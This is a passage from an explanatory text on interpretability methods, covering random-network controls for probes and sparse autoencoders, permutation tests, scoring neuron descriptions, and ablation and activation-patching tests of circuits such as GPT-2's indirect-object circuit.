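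A control task also has to test for the shortcut a probe could use in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, to measure how well the probe can do from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe can distinguish successes from failures within a position. All 50 main probes beat the second control.

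### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder might seem less likely to invent structure than a probe, because nobody tells it what to look for. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the following versions of each model:

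- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

The team expected the last version to fail. For each autoencoder, they picked 100 entries at random, and a language model wrote a description of each entry from the text that activated it. They then gave the language model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to predict whether the marks were in the right places. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

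In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the version with inconsistent embeddings scored close to 0.5. Reconstruction quality showed broadly the same pattern. High scores therefore depended mainly on each word having the same embedding every time, and did not require the network to have learned anything. In the smallest models, the randomized networks scored lower, so the overlap was smaller. Bricken and colleagues had also found in 2023 that such scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

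Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the networks. Let $p_t$ be the share of an entry's total activation that falls on token $t$, counted over the passages that activate the entry most. They computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t .$$

With logarithms to base 2, an entry that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomized models it tended to stay low, which suggests that many entries responded to only one token or a few. Such entries are easy to describe correctly, and a description like "responds to the word *Tuesday*" can get full marks when descriptions are scored only for accuracy.

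Entropy only roughly measures abstractness, because an entry that responds to a random jumble of tokens also has high entropy. The version with inconsistent embeddings had consistently high entropy for roughly this reason, so entropy is useful only alongside the description score. The overlap may also be partly specific to language. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that concepts in text are often rare and closely tied to particular words, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be.

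### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A good score could also come from the autoencoder, even when the network is fully trained. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats randomizing the autoencoder and randomizing the network as tests for different sources of apparent interpretability. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested randomized autoencoders, mainly on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

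An autoencoder's encoder determines which entries are active, and its decoder holds the direction that each entry contributes. In one baseline, the team froze the decoder directions at random values and trained everything else. In another, they froze the encoder's weights at random values. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. If the usual tests detect real features, a normal autoencoder should easily score higher on them than all three baselines.

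The normal autoencoder did only slightly better than the soft-frozen one on two measures. It explained 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen one. With a different type of autoencoder, a language model's descriptions were right 90% of the time for the normal version and 88% for the soft-frozen one. The team also tested causal editing, in which a researcher changes some entries so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The normal autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher activity levels, and the soft-frozen one reached 0.78.

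However, the soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, because training can still change its directions substantially. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point $r$ can be written as $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $u$ is a unit direction at right angles to $r$. Training can turn $u$ toward any such direction, and the result has a similarity of 0.6 with $u$, almost 30 times the typical value for random directions.

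The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse on some measures. They explained only 58% of the variance with a random decoder and 60% with a random encoder. On causal editing, they scored between 0.57 and 0.62 with a random decoder and 0.63 with a random encoder. Learned directions therefore matter for reconstruction and editing. About 30% of the random encoder's entries had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

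Sparse probing, which measures how well a single entry can identify a concept such as the sentiment of a review, was the worst test at distinguishing normal autoencoders from partly random ones. With 225 entries active at a time, an autoencoder with a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as a normal one, and one with a random encoder scored 0.65. These autoencoders have 73,728 entries, and the test selects the one that fits each concept best. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among so many entries, some will match a concept by chance.

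Korznikov and colleagues also tried artificial data, for which the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder on this data, each with 3,200 entries and the correct level of sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of which were among the most common. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered 3 out of 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the data well whether it finds nearly all of the features or almost none. The artificial features occur independently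 of one another, unlike those in real text, but Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder.

### A random BERT and a test against chance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. By a standard analysis of the time, parts of the salmon's brain predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

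Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced the same kind of result with BERT, a widely used language model. They gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then split each layer's activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and tested each component for correlation with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. With 50 components in each of 12 layers, for example, about 30 of the 600 tests would be expected to reach that level by chance. Méloux and colleagues deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and say they would not expect these correlations to remain significant if they had.

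A probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, on sentences it had not seen in training. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't explain this away, because a random network's activations still depend on the words in the review. The trouble is with the comparison to guessing, which is too easy to beat. Méloux and colleagues therefore compare the trained network with random ones:

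1. Choose a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on fresh data.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and call the result $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Make $B$ random versions of the network.
4. Repeat the entire method on each one, including training a new probe, to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
5. Count how many of these are at least as large as $T_{\text{obs}}$, and compute

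$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The added 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network's score would be one of $B+1$ scores drawn in the same way, each equally likely to be the highest. The trained network would then score highest by chance with probability $1/(B+1)$, so $B$ random networks cannot justify a smaller p-value. With $B=20$, the minimum is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

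Twenty random networks are enough for a single test at the $0.05$ threshold, but only if the trained network scores higher than all of them. If one random network matches or exceeds its score, the p-value is $2/21 \approx 0.095$. Testing 12 layers separately brings back the multiple-comparisons problem from the dead salmon study. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 12, and reaching $0.05/12$ takes at least 239 random networks. Using each network's best layer as its score also corrects the problem and needs only 20.

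Méloux and colleagues ran the test layer by layer on three kinds of probe, with 20 random networks each time. For sentiment, every layer of trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from the random networks. The gap grew in later layers, so a test with more random networks might detect a difference. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers passed, and their advantage over the random networks was much smaller than their advantage over a simple baseline.

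The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, repeating part of an earlier study of whether language models represent geography. Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomized the rest of Pythia-160m. The embeddings alone accounted for about 12% of the variance in the coordinates, much more than guessing would. By the last layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline. Training had therefore added geographical information in the layers above the embeddings, but if the trained model had been compared only with guessing, the information already in the embeddings would have been attributed to those layers too.

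### Choosing what to randomize

Randomizing every weight removes a lot at once. Méloux and colleagues list milder null controls, several of which take no more computation than running the model once, and other studies use similar ones. Each of these controls leaves more of the network or data intact, so it tests a narrower hypothesis.

| What the researcher changes | Question it helps to answer |
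|---|---|
| All weights except the embeddings | Was the structure already in the embeddings? |
| The weights of one block | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| The axes, by randomly rotating the activations | Are these neurons special, or would any set of axes do? |
| The labels, by shuffling them | Does the fitting procedure find a pattern when there is none? |
| The amount of training, by using an earlier checkpoint | When in training does the structure appear? |

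Some controls are useless for testing some methods. For example, a rotation $R$ leaves dot products unchanged, so a linear probe with weights $w$ can be replaced by one with weights $Rw$ that gives identical answers on the rotated activations. A rotation therefore can't test a linear probe, but it can test claims about individual neurons, such as Cammarata's. It keeps all the information in a layer but changes how that information is distributed across neurons, so if the new axes are as easy to label as the original neurons, the neurons have no special status.

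Shuffled labels can also be too weak a control. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to networks trained to solve physics equations. The networks' activations and the concepts of interest both vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values destroys its smoothness, so every concept in the study passed the shuffled-label test by a wide margin. The study instead uses five untrained networks and a set of networks trained on other equations as controls, and counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the controls' results.

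*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) estimates a direction linked to a cue in the prompt, then edits the model's activations along it. It compares the effect with two nulls. The first uses a random direction drawn to match the overall spread of the activations, which tests whether any typical direction would have affected the output. The second shuffles the labels and repeats the whole estimation, which tests whether the fitting procedure would have produced the effect without the cue. The shuffled-label null was stricter here, and it was the one that discriminated. In general, which null is stricter depends on what else in the data or the procedure could produce the result.

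### What a random network passes on

The main objection to these controls is that a random network isn't empty. Heap and colleagues raise it themselves: a random network still does something simple to its input, and an autoencoder might describe that correctly. Suppose that an input is a sparse mixture of features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of strengths that are mostly near zero, the columns of $D$ are the features' directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

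$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

The list $z$ is the same as before, and only the directions have changed. An autoencoder trained on $Wx$ could therefore find real features of the input, and a label such as "the word *Tuesday*" could be accurate.

In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with ReLUs seemed to preserve sparse structure in their input. But these networks also made unstructured noise look sparser, so some of what an autoencoder finds may come from the architecture rather than the input. Heap and colleagues do not settle which effect is more important in transformers.

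I think the objection refutes the broad conclusion that labels found in random networks must be false, but not the narrower one that a label can be correct about what the activations represent and still give no evidence of a learned computation. A random layer also carries information about which word came last, but that doesn't matter if someone claims only that a layer carries this information. The random BERT matters a great deal if they claim that the network learned to work out the sentiment of a review.

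The control also tests where a feature came from, not whether the network uses it. Word identity is available in a transformer with random weights, but a trained one could hardly predict text without it. Discarding every feature that also appears in random networks would therefore remove some of the most important inputs to the learned computation.

Passing the control is a low bar, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. A program that turned a network's weights directly into coloured pixels would pass the randomization test for saliency maps, because changing any weight would change the picture, but it would explain nothing. The dog-head probe would very likely pass as well, even though its description of the layer is wrong. It relies on simpler detectors that came from training, so it should score higher on the trained network than on any of the 20 random ones, which would give a p-value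 of 0.048. Scoring higher than on random networks shows that training changed something the method can measure, but many incompatible explanations could do that equally well.

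## Testing neuron and feature descriptions by prediction

A label for a neuron or an autoencoder feature implies predictions about inputs that weren't used to write it. If the label is "questions about songs", the unit should fire on new questions about songs and stay silent on everything else. Testing these predictions catches labels that describe only part of what a unit responds to. Controls on random networks can miss this error because a unit shaped by training can still have an incomplete label.

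Researchers usually label a unit by reading the ten or twenty passages that activate it most strongly, which makes this error more likely. For a neuron that runs on a billion tokens, this method ignores nearly all of the activations. The top examples also depend on which texts are in the dataset.

### A BERT neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that what a neuron appears to represent can depend heavily on the dataset. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 in the last layer most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences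 described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. They didn't know whether a set held top sentences or random ones.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
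|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences rarely had them. But random directions produced them as readily as neurons did, so finding one is weak evidence about the neuron. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

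Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from the same dataset lie close together, and within a dataset, so do sentences on similar subjects. The sentences farthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a subject, even if the direction doesn't represent anything. A different dataset occupies a different region, so its farthest sentences share some other subject. The 1% of Quora sentences most distant from the rest also accounted for 48% of all top activations, although the illusion persisted when the team left them out. The annotators contributed too, since one found a pattern in 56% of directions while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

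Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets, although the top ten sentences were a poor way to find them. The team divided each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted particular words in each group. Five counts in random order would rise or fall steadily from group to group with probability $2/5! \approx 1.7\%$. In a single dataset, the counts did so for 23 to 30% of the neuron and word pairs. They did so in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, compared with about one pair in 13 million if the orders were random and independent.

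The "neurons" here are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output for a special token that summarises the sentence. They are not the units inside MLP blocks, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the result may not hold for the neurons that Cammarata considers readable.

### Top examples and a full sample

Suppose a neuron responds to questions about what something means, and most strongly to questions about what a song means. These invented numbers describe its behaviour on 1,000 passages.

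| Kind of passage | Passages | Activation | Prediction from "questions about songs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this song mean? | 10 | 9 | fires |
| Other questions about songs | 40 | 0 | silent in fact, but the label predicts firing |
| What does this word mean? | 150 | 3 | fires in fact, but the label predicts silence |
| Everything else | 800 | 0 | silent |

The top ten passages are all questions about songs, so the label fits them all. On the full sample, the label predicts that the neuron will fire on 50 passages, and the neuron fires on 10 of these. The label's precision, the share of predicted firings that are real, is 20%. The neuron fires on 160 passages in total, so the label's recall, the share of real firings that it predicts, is about 6%.

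Accuracy alone does not reveal the label's failure. The label is correct for 810 of the 1,000 passages, or 81%, but predicting that the neuron never fires would be correct for 84%. Any test of a label therefore needs examples from the unit's whole range and a fair number of cases where the unit fires. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes guidelines for writing labels that hold across more of the contexts in which a feature is active.

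### Simulating a neuron from its description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the labelling and the test at OpenAI. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the method, an explainer model receives a sequence of tokens together with a neuron's activation on each, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. A simulator model then uses the explanation to predict an activation for every token in a text. If $a$ is the list of real activations and $s$ the list of simulated ones, the score is their correlation,

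$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s},$$

which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. For the neuron in the example above, a simulator that outputs 1 for every question about songs and 0 otherwise gets 0.21 on the full sample. If the sample held only the top ten passages and ten from the last row, it would get 1.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. It acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. They also improved when more capable models wrote the explanations, and when the explained model had a different activation function.

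A low score is hard to interpret, because the explanation may be bad, the simulator may have applied a good explanation badly, or the neuron may have no short description. A wrong explanation can also score well if it leads to nearly the same predictions as the right one. For example, if every recipe in a dataset gives weights in grams, "recipes" and "weights in grams" can both score well for a neuron that responds to only one of them. A chemistry text, or a recipe that measures in cups, would distinguish the two explanations, but a random sample may contain neither.

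### False positives and false negatives

The research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision, while the label "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow and has high precision but low recall. EleutherAI argues that simulation scoring favours broad labels, because a simulator can predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation with the feature's real activations.

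The strength of the bias depends on the text. Suppose the feature is active on 20 of 1,000 tokens. A broad label that marks those 20 and 20 others gets a correlation of 0.70, and so does a narrow label that marks only 10 of the 20. In a random sample, the two mistakes therefore lower the correlation about equally, though the correlation doesn't show which one the label makes. If the researcher picks passages because the feature is active in them, most occurrences of "stop" will follow "don't" or "won't", and the broad label's correlation will hardly drop.

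Detection is a simpler test. A language model reads a unit's label and decides which whole passages make the unit fire. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies this test to 100 randomly chosen neurons in a language model that lets only its strongest activations through. GPT-4o-mini writes a label from each neuron's top contexts, then uses the label to classify 20 new passages. The neuron is active in ten of them, sampled in proportion to activation strength, and silent in the other ten. The average accuracy was 0.866, 43% higher than for a dense model with the same prediction error. The dense model's accuracy was therefore about 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

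The score depends heavily on how the ten active passages are chosen. On the same test, the song label would score about 0.98 if they were the top ten. If they were sampled in proportion to activation strength, only a sixth of them would be about songs, and the score would fall to 0.56.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the GPT-4 explanations from the OpenAI project against a stricter standard. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all inputs that refer to some concept, and only on those. An explanation is therefore wrong to the extent that the neuron fails to activate on inputs that refer to the concept or activates on inputs that don't. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates. The team also tested whether the neurons causally represented the concepts named in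 their explanations, and found little or no effect. They concluded by questioning whether natural language is a good medium for explanations and whether neurons are the right level to explain.

Scores of this kind helped persuade many researchers to replace neurons with learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that neurons are about as interpretable as transcoder features when only the neurons' strongest activations are counted. Many transcoder features also closely track individual neurons. For image models, however, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, found in experiments with human participants that features from learned dictionaries did better than neurons.

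### Labels that fit too much and labels for effects

A label can accurately describe one feature and also fit others. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test by McCann (2026) for "descriptive collision", in which one explanation also fits unrelated features. Suppose the label "words in legal documents" scores 0.90 on its own feature and 0.88 on thirty others. The label barely distinguishes this feature from the rest, but a researcher who saw only the 0.90 could not tell. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate the support for a label as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and as moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen activating and non-activating examples. Stronger support requires tests on near misses and deliberate counterexamples, and a comparison with similar features.

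All these tests concern the inputs that make a unit fire. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish descriptions of those inputs from output-oriented descriptions, which predict what a feature contributes to the text the model generates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) studied the output-oriented kind. The two kinds can differ completely. Shone and Dunlap checked an automated description of a Llama neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John". Like most such descriptions, it says when the neuron fires, and it doesn't mention John. It could predict every firing correctly and still omit the neuron's effect on the output, which is the fact that makes sense of the firings.

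### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a November 2026 study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Because a neuron can have more than one meaning, they also sorted its firings into "modes", groups in which it performs the same function. Most neurons had one mode, or one that had far more causal effect than the others. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons remained polysemantic.

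In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. That compares well with the earlier results, but random text makes the test easier. It rarely mentions any American state, so the description "American states" might score almost as well as "Colorado" for the Colorado neuron.

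The figure is also a weaker guide to precision in ordinary use than it seems. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, and the neuron fires in 1% of passages. In 10,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 where it doesn't, so only 16% of its flags are correct. The 1% is illustrative, but neurons that fire rarely are the ones with crisp descriptions.

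The simulation test goes further than the one from 2023 because it measures how much errors in the simulation harm the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activations, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted simulated ones. The simulations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For instance, if removing a neuron raised the prediction error by 10 units, and the best possible restoration would lower it by 8, the simulation would lower it by about 5.8. An error on a token where the neuron hardly matters has little effect on this score, but it might greatly reduce a score based on correlation.

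For input synthesis, the researchers used the descriptions to write new text, some of which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the described property causes the firing, because a label that matched the corpus by chance would be a poor guide to writing more extreme cases. But the test can't rule out other causes. Someone who wrote more and more emphatic questions about the meaning of songs would make the invented neuron above fire strongly and never learn about the 150 questions about words.

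The simulation result covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that the model depends more on stronger activations, which they can also describe more precisely. This is a serious but partial answer to the complaint that top examples are unrepresentative, since the weak activations nobody reads may not matter much. The top 3% of a billion activations is still 30 million, far more than the top twenty examples a researcher might read. Average loss rises only slightly without the weak activations, but that small average rise could hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs.

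testingthewaters lists some inputs worth trying: gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strings that are known to make models behave strangely, and random patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The same post suggests comparing an explanation with what someone could predict from just reading the prompt. This is a demanding baseline, because a description that says "fires on Colorado" adds little for a reader who can already see that the text is about Denver.

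A description can perfectly predict when a unit fires without showing what the network does with the unit's activation. The label "dog heads" would predict whether the dog-head probe's sum is high on nearly every ordinary photograph, so it would pass a detection test. Correcting the label to "snouts, fur and eyes together" would improve the predictions, but it would not show whether any later layer uses the sum. To find that out, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens.

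## Testing explanations by changing the network's internal states

To test whether a network uses a component, researchers run the network, change the component's activations partway through, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If an explanation is correct that the component carries the information behind an answer, changing those activations should change the answer in a predictable way.

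### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation removes a component's contribution, but the later layers still need a number in its place, so the researcher has to choose one. Suppose an attention head outputs 6 when a sentence is a question and 4 when it isn't, and both kinds of sentence are equally common.

| Method | What replaces the activation | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
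| Mean ablation | The component's average over a set of inputs | 5 |
| Resample ablation | The component's activation on another input, drawn at random | 4 or 6 |

Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove the information about questions. Zero ablation also removes the head's average output of roughly 5, which later layers may have come to depend on as if it were a bias, so the network could fail for reasons unrelated to questions. Mean ablation keeps this constant, although the head never outputs 5. Resample ablation uses only values that the head does produce, and breaks the link between the value and the input.

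In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores one component's activation from that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the same component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

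An interchange intervention is the same operation, but the researcher compares the result with the prediction of a proposed algorithm. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a network adds three numbers by computing $x+y$, storing the result at some location $\ell$, and then adding $z$. Take $(1,2,3)$ as the base input and $(4,5,6)$ as the source. Replacing the algorithm's intermediate sum with its value from the source, $4+5=9$, changes the algorithm's output to $9+3=12$, which is not the correct sum for either input. The researcher then replaces the network's activation at $\ell$ with its value from the source and checks whether the network also outputs 12.

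Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true. For $n$ pairs of a base $b_i$ and a source $s_i$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{\ell \leftarrow s_i}(b_i) = A_{v \leftarrow s_i}(b_i)\,\big].$$

Here $N$ is the network and $A$ is the algorithm. The arrows mean that the location $\ell$, or the algorithm's variable $v$, takes its value from the source, and the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. A score of 100% shows that the network and the algorithm agree under every intervention the researcher tried. A low score is less informative, because the researcher chooses which location to pair with which variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that someone who tests the wrong pairings may miss a structure that exists.

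### A circuit for finding the indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. The paper studies how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A short algorithm can do this task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

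The team measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56, and the model gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's activation only along chosen routes and so separates its direct influence from what it does through other heads. They arrived at 26 heads:

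- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", look back at the first, and signal that the name has already occurred. Induction heads send the same signal by another route, with help from heads that copy information from the previous token.
- S-inhibition heads carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
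- Negative name mover heads push the output away from the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the cost of confident mistakes.
- Backup name mover heads mostly matter when the regular name movers are missing.

Some of the evidence for these labels comes from the weights. When the team applied a name mover's weights to the representation of a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The explanation also predicts that if the signal is that a name has occurred twice, a second mention of Mary should confuse the model. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of John did not increase errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the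 circuit.

The explanation leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is mean-ablated. They computed the means over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated. Mean ablation therefore keeps the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which name.

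| Criterion | What the team computed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: the circuit does the task as well as the model | $\lvert F(M)-F(C)\rvert$, which should be small | 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's 3.56 |
| Completeness: the circuit has every part the model uses | $\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$, which should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit | Small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, up to 3.09 for sets found by search |
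| Minimality: the circuit has no idle parts | $\lvert F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\rvert$, which should be large for some $K$, for each head $v$ | At least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

Completeness matters because a network may have more than one circuit for the same task. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either one works. A researcher who has found only $C_1$ will measure perfect faithfulness. Setting $K=C_1$ reveals the omission, because removing $C_1$ leaves the researcher's circuit empty, while the model can still do the task with $C_2$.

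Testing every $K$ would take too long, as 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. The team therefore also built sets one node at a time, each time adding the node that increased the mismatch most. The worst set found this way had a mismatch of 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes in ways the team could not interpret.

It is also worrying that a worse explanation scored better on faithfulness. A deliberately simple circuit, which omitted the backup and negative name movers among other heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. The milder completeness tests, which removed random sets or whole classes of heads, did show that the simple circuit was less complete, but under the step-by-step search the two circuits were about equally incomplete.

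### Layers that make up for the damage

When Wang and colleagues removed all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They suspected that the backup heads developed because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so would favour networks with spare parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

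Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with every other layer held at its normal value. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because damage to one layer could spread to others.

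Suppose a layer directly adds 2 to the logit for "baseball" after a prompt about a baseball player. When someone ablates the layer, later layers add 1.4 more than usual in response, so the logit falls by only 0.6. McGrath and colleagues measured about this much compensation, 70%, in the middle layers over 1,209 factual prompts. Part of it came from a later attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred token and lowered it less when the ablation had already reduced it. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

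A small change after an ablation therefore doesn't show that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the more important a component is, the more likely others are to compensate for its loss. Automated methods that find circuits by discarding components that seem to make little difference could therefore discard important ones. Compensation also makes "responsible for the answer" ambiguous, since one layer produces the answer in the intact network and others help produce it after the ablation. The experiments tested whole layers, so they don't show which heads or directions compensate.

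### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The 87% for the indirect object circuit comes from one particular way of measuring it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that any such measurement involves, including the replacement value, the token positions at which to ablate, and whether to ablate whole components (nodes) or single connections between them (edges). They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

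They then changed these choices for the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections, or edges, but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also fell when ablation was applied at every token position rather than only at those outside the circuit's description. Some combinations gave scores below 0% or above 100%. Edge ablation at specific positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

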